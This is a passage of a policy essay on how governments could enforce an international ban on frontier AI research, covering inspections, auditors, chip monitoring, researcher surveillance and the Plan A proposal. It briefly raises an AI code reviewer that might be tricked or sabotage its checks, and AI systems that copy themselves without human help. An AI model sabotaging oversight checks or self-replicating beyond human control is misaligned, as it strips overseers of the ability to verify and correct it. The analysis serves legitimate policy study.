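Scher considers whistleblowing one of the least intrusive methods. That seems right, since officials look only at people someone has reported. But a large reward could tempt people to accuse rivals or former colleagues, and few officials could quickly tell whether an unfamiliar AI experiment was illegal.

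Intelligence agencies would watch known high-risk researchers and look for unknown ones. They could search financial records for chip rentals or hiring, and read what people publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already collects scientific papers for a similar purpose. Unlike reading published papers, searching everyone's payments for chip rentals would intrude on the privacy of many people, most of them students and start-ups.

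American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who had done restricted work before the ban or who now did closely related work, and would keep track of where they worked. Each researcher's own government could supervise the interviews. The draft cites a 1994 precedent, a centre that found peaceful jobs for Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. Paying researchers to do other work would be much less oppressive than threatening them with prison, and might give them a reason to stay in touch with officials.

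Scher also suggests better lie detectors, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. An innocent researcher who is nervous under questioning could therefore have every computer in their home searched.

### Inspections at short notice

Under Scher's proposal for international warrants, a judge appointed with the host country's consent might have to approve each search. This would protect people from overzealous foreign inspectors and stop a government from being lenient with its own projects.

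The closest existing arrangement is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has used this power. A government that demanded an inspection would reveal some of what its spies knew, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

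The draft AI treaty would make such inspections harder to start than the chemical weapons treaty does. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of a 41-country council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection. The host country would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in, while officials watched the site and searched people and vehicles leaving it. Although a missile is hard to remove in that time, someone could erase a server's disks long before the inspectors got inside.

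Each country would also face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. If governments brought 99% of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, the rest would fill about 20,000 eight-chip machines, nearly all of them lawful. Inspectors could visit only a tiny fraction of these machines and would need tips to know which ones. Domestic police could make more visits but would have the same difficulty choosing where to go. Scher acknowledges that clusters this small are effectively undetectable.

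### Auditors, code review and chip monitoring

Monitoring a company that has declared itself is much easier. Resident auditors have precedents outside nuclear power. American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are on site. An auditor in an AI company would see meetings, plans and experiments, and would learn many trade secrets.

Scher prefers automated code review because it could reveal less to inspectors. An AI system would read all of the company's code and experiment logs but report only whether it had found a violation. Shulman's idea of using machines for monitoring makes some sense here, since the company would know about the system and could help test it. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. They would also need some assurance that the reviewer was not trying to sabotage the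 checks.

A cheaper method could be to have five or more employees from different departments regularly sign a statement that the company was doing no banned research. A much harsher one might require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that recorded what they did.

Officials could also monitor what chips are running. To enforce a ban on only some kinds of research, they would need to know more than whether a chip is training a model. Scher suggests using software to look for signs of banned work in the questions people send to AI models, the models' answers and the tools the models use. AI companies already screen conversations for some forbidden uses, but they would have difficulty proving to foreign inspectors that they screen every conversation.

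Running a model takes few chips, so this method would give strong assurance only if nearly every relevant cluster were monitored. The technology is not ready either. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty, such as secure counters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are also the least developed. Ansari suggests settling for chips that reveal tampering, much as the IAEA's seals do at nuclear sites, instead of requiring tamper-proof chips.

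Scher and colleagues left the use of existing AI models largely unrestricted because models in August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to banned research. That assumption is out of date, given how many research tasks OpenAI's agents were completing by October 2026. A treaty signed now might have to cover, from the start, what people ask AI models. That would bring hundreds of millions of ordinary users under a system designed for a few thousand specialists.

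### How many researchers would carry on

Scher's figure of tens of thousands of relevant researchers comes from rough counts in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited on six leading models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated about 5,000 technical staff. The main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets, had 8 million users in April 2025. Its user count is a better guide to how many people might adapt an existing model, and watching them all would bring back the problem of false alarms.

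Scher expects most researchers to obey a ban, because those who broke it would risk prison, lose funding and face disapproval from colleagues. He also expects companies to stop investing. He informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law.

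Without a ban on research, the 16-chip limit would lose its value over about two and a half years. If progress slows in proportion to research effort, a ban that left 10% of the effort in place would extend this to about 25 years, and one that left 1% would extend it to 250.

Progress may slow less than Scher estimates, because the people who carried on would probably be unusually committed, AI agents could do some of the work of those who stopped, and one good idea can be worth years of routine improvements. But if even the less favourable end of Scher's range is roughly right, a ban could greatly delay frontier AI development without catching every small group. That would be much less reassuring if the concern were a single successful attack with tools that already exist.

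### The danger of repression

Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also do damage by enforcing the rules badly. As an example of misuse, a government could use a register of AI specialists that includes their jobs, contacts and interviews to harass researchers who criticised its use of AI.

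Scher and colleagues have a broader answer to the charge that their treaty would encourage authoritarian government. They think the present course is worse because it might leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries.

Whether the monitoring is worthwhile depends on whether superintelligence is fairly close and whether the treaty would prevent it. If either assumption is wrong, people would be monitored for little benefit. Joint control would also do little to protect dissidents, since the two governments in charge could agree to overlook each other's conduct at home.

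### How governments could lose the option

Even people who oppose a ban today may want governments to be able to impose one later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 developments that could make this harder, from chip smuggling to a war between the United States and China. Barnett, another of the four who drafted the treaty, judges four of them reversible and six difficult to reverse. The other five would be almost impossible to undo:

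- continued algorithmic progress
- new approaches to AI, including models that gain ability by reasoning for longer
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI systems that can survive and copy themselves without human help

The third item may be hard to reverse, because a company could delete every copy of the model and still be unable to prove it. Developers make many copies of a model's weights during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Because the model could run on a few chips, governments would have to extend their monitoring to very small clusters. Advances in distributed training, which splits one training run among separate sites, could have a similar effect.

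Barnett points out that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should prepare early. This is a sensible argument for cheap, reversible precautions, such as locating large clusters. It is a weaker argument for restricting individuals, because the same uncertainty would justify acting immediately in any year, whatever the evidence.

Most of Barnett's recommendations concern large companies and diplomacy, but one would directly affect small groups. Governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies instead. This would leave fewer chips in private homes and more with cloud companies, which can refuse customers. It would also make it harder for a hospital or human rights group to keep sensitive data on its own machines.

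### Plan A and the comparison with prescription drugs

A second proposal would slow AI development without stopping it. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and all AI research becomes public so that each country can see what the others are doing. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

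Publishing everything would make it harder for a large company to hide a breakthrough, but it would also give small groups the best methods. The MIRI draft, by contrast, is meant to stop people from discovering or sharing such methods.

Neither plan has much political support yet. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about how well governments could find secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty" about it.

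Several critics objected that Plan A's chip rules would create a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, replied that the rules resemble ordinary American regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, wrote some of the plan's text, as he acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

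| Stage | Addictive medicines | AI chips under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Registration and inspection | Registration and inspection |
| Business that buys the product | Pharmacies register, accept inspection and prove their security | Buyers register, accept inspection and need permission to resell |
| Place of use | Pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult | Data centres register, prove their security and publish basic facts about training runs |

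The United States or China would eventually also be able to halt the chips remotely. Alexander expects the rules to annoy the chip industry and raise prices by perhaps a few per cent. Controlled medicines offer some support for this. Xanax costs about $14 a month, and its regulation has not turned the United States into a police state, though doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages.

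The comparison works well for factories and large data centres because there are few of them, rich companies own them, and governments inspect many other industries in the same way. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop or phone, although Alexander says governments might tax or redesign consumer chips if production roughly doubled.

This approach works less well for research on a few chips. A new buyer of eight H100s would presumably have to register, but someone who already owned them would not appear in the records unless they came forward. A group that rented chips would be a customer of a registered data centre, whose public entry might list only the size of its training runs. Alexander uses Google as his example of a buyer and does not say how inspectors would deal with a buyer who kept one server at home.

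Medicines are also easier to check than AI research. An inspector can count the tablets in a pharmacy and compare the number with the sales records, but one looking for banned research would have to examine what the chips were computing. The drug rules affect more people than Alexander suggests when he writes that most people outside the factories "weren't affected in any way", since the database records everyone who fills a prescription for Xanax.

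His essay mentions a better comparison for small groups, the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids without warning, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports. Like a ban on research, it applies to what individuals do in private, so police rely on informants, searches and undercover officers. Scher's catalogue includes all three, and he cites drug enforcement as a precedent for sting operations. Plan A avoids most of this policing because it concentrates on the supply of chips rather than on finding everyone who experiments with them.

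The part of Plan A that would affect small groups most is a ban on new open-weight models from 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom. Governments would only have to stop large companies from releasing the models, so the ban would not involve surveillance of the public. People could keep any open model released before the ban, though small groups would gradually fall behind. Alexander expects open models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within six to 12 months of his July essay if the trend holds.

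A more cautious approach is to develop ways to verify a treaty before deciding whether to have one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology, learn more about automated AI research and prepare society to withstand disruption. They are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. One of their conditions is that a measure should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Paying engineers to build a secure chip counter easily meets that condition, but a permanent register of researchers probably would not.
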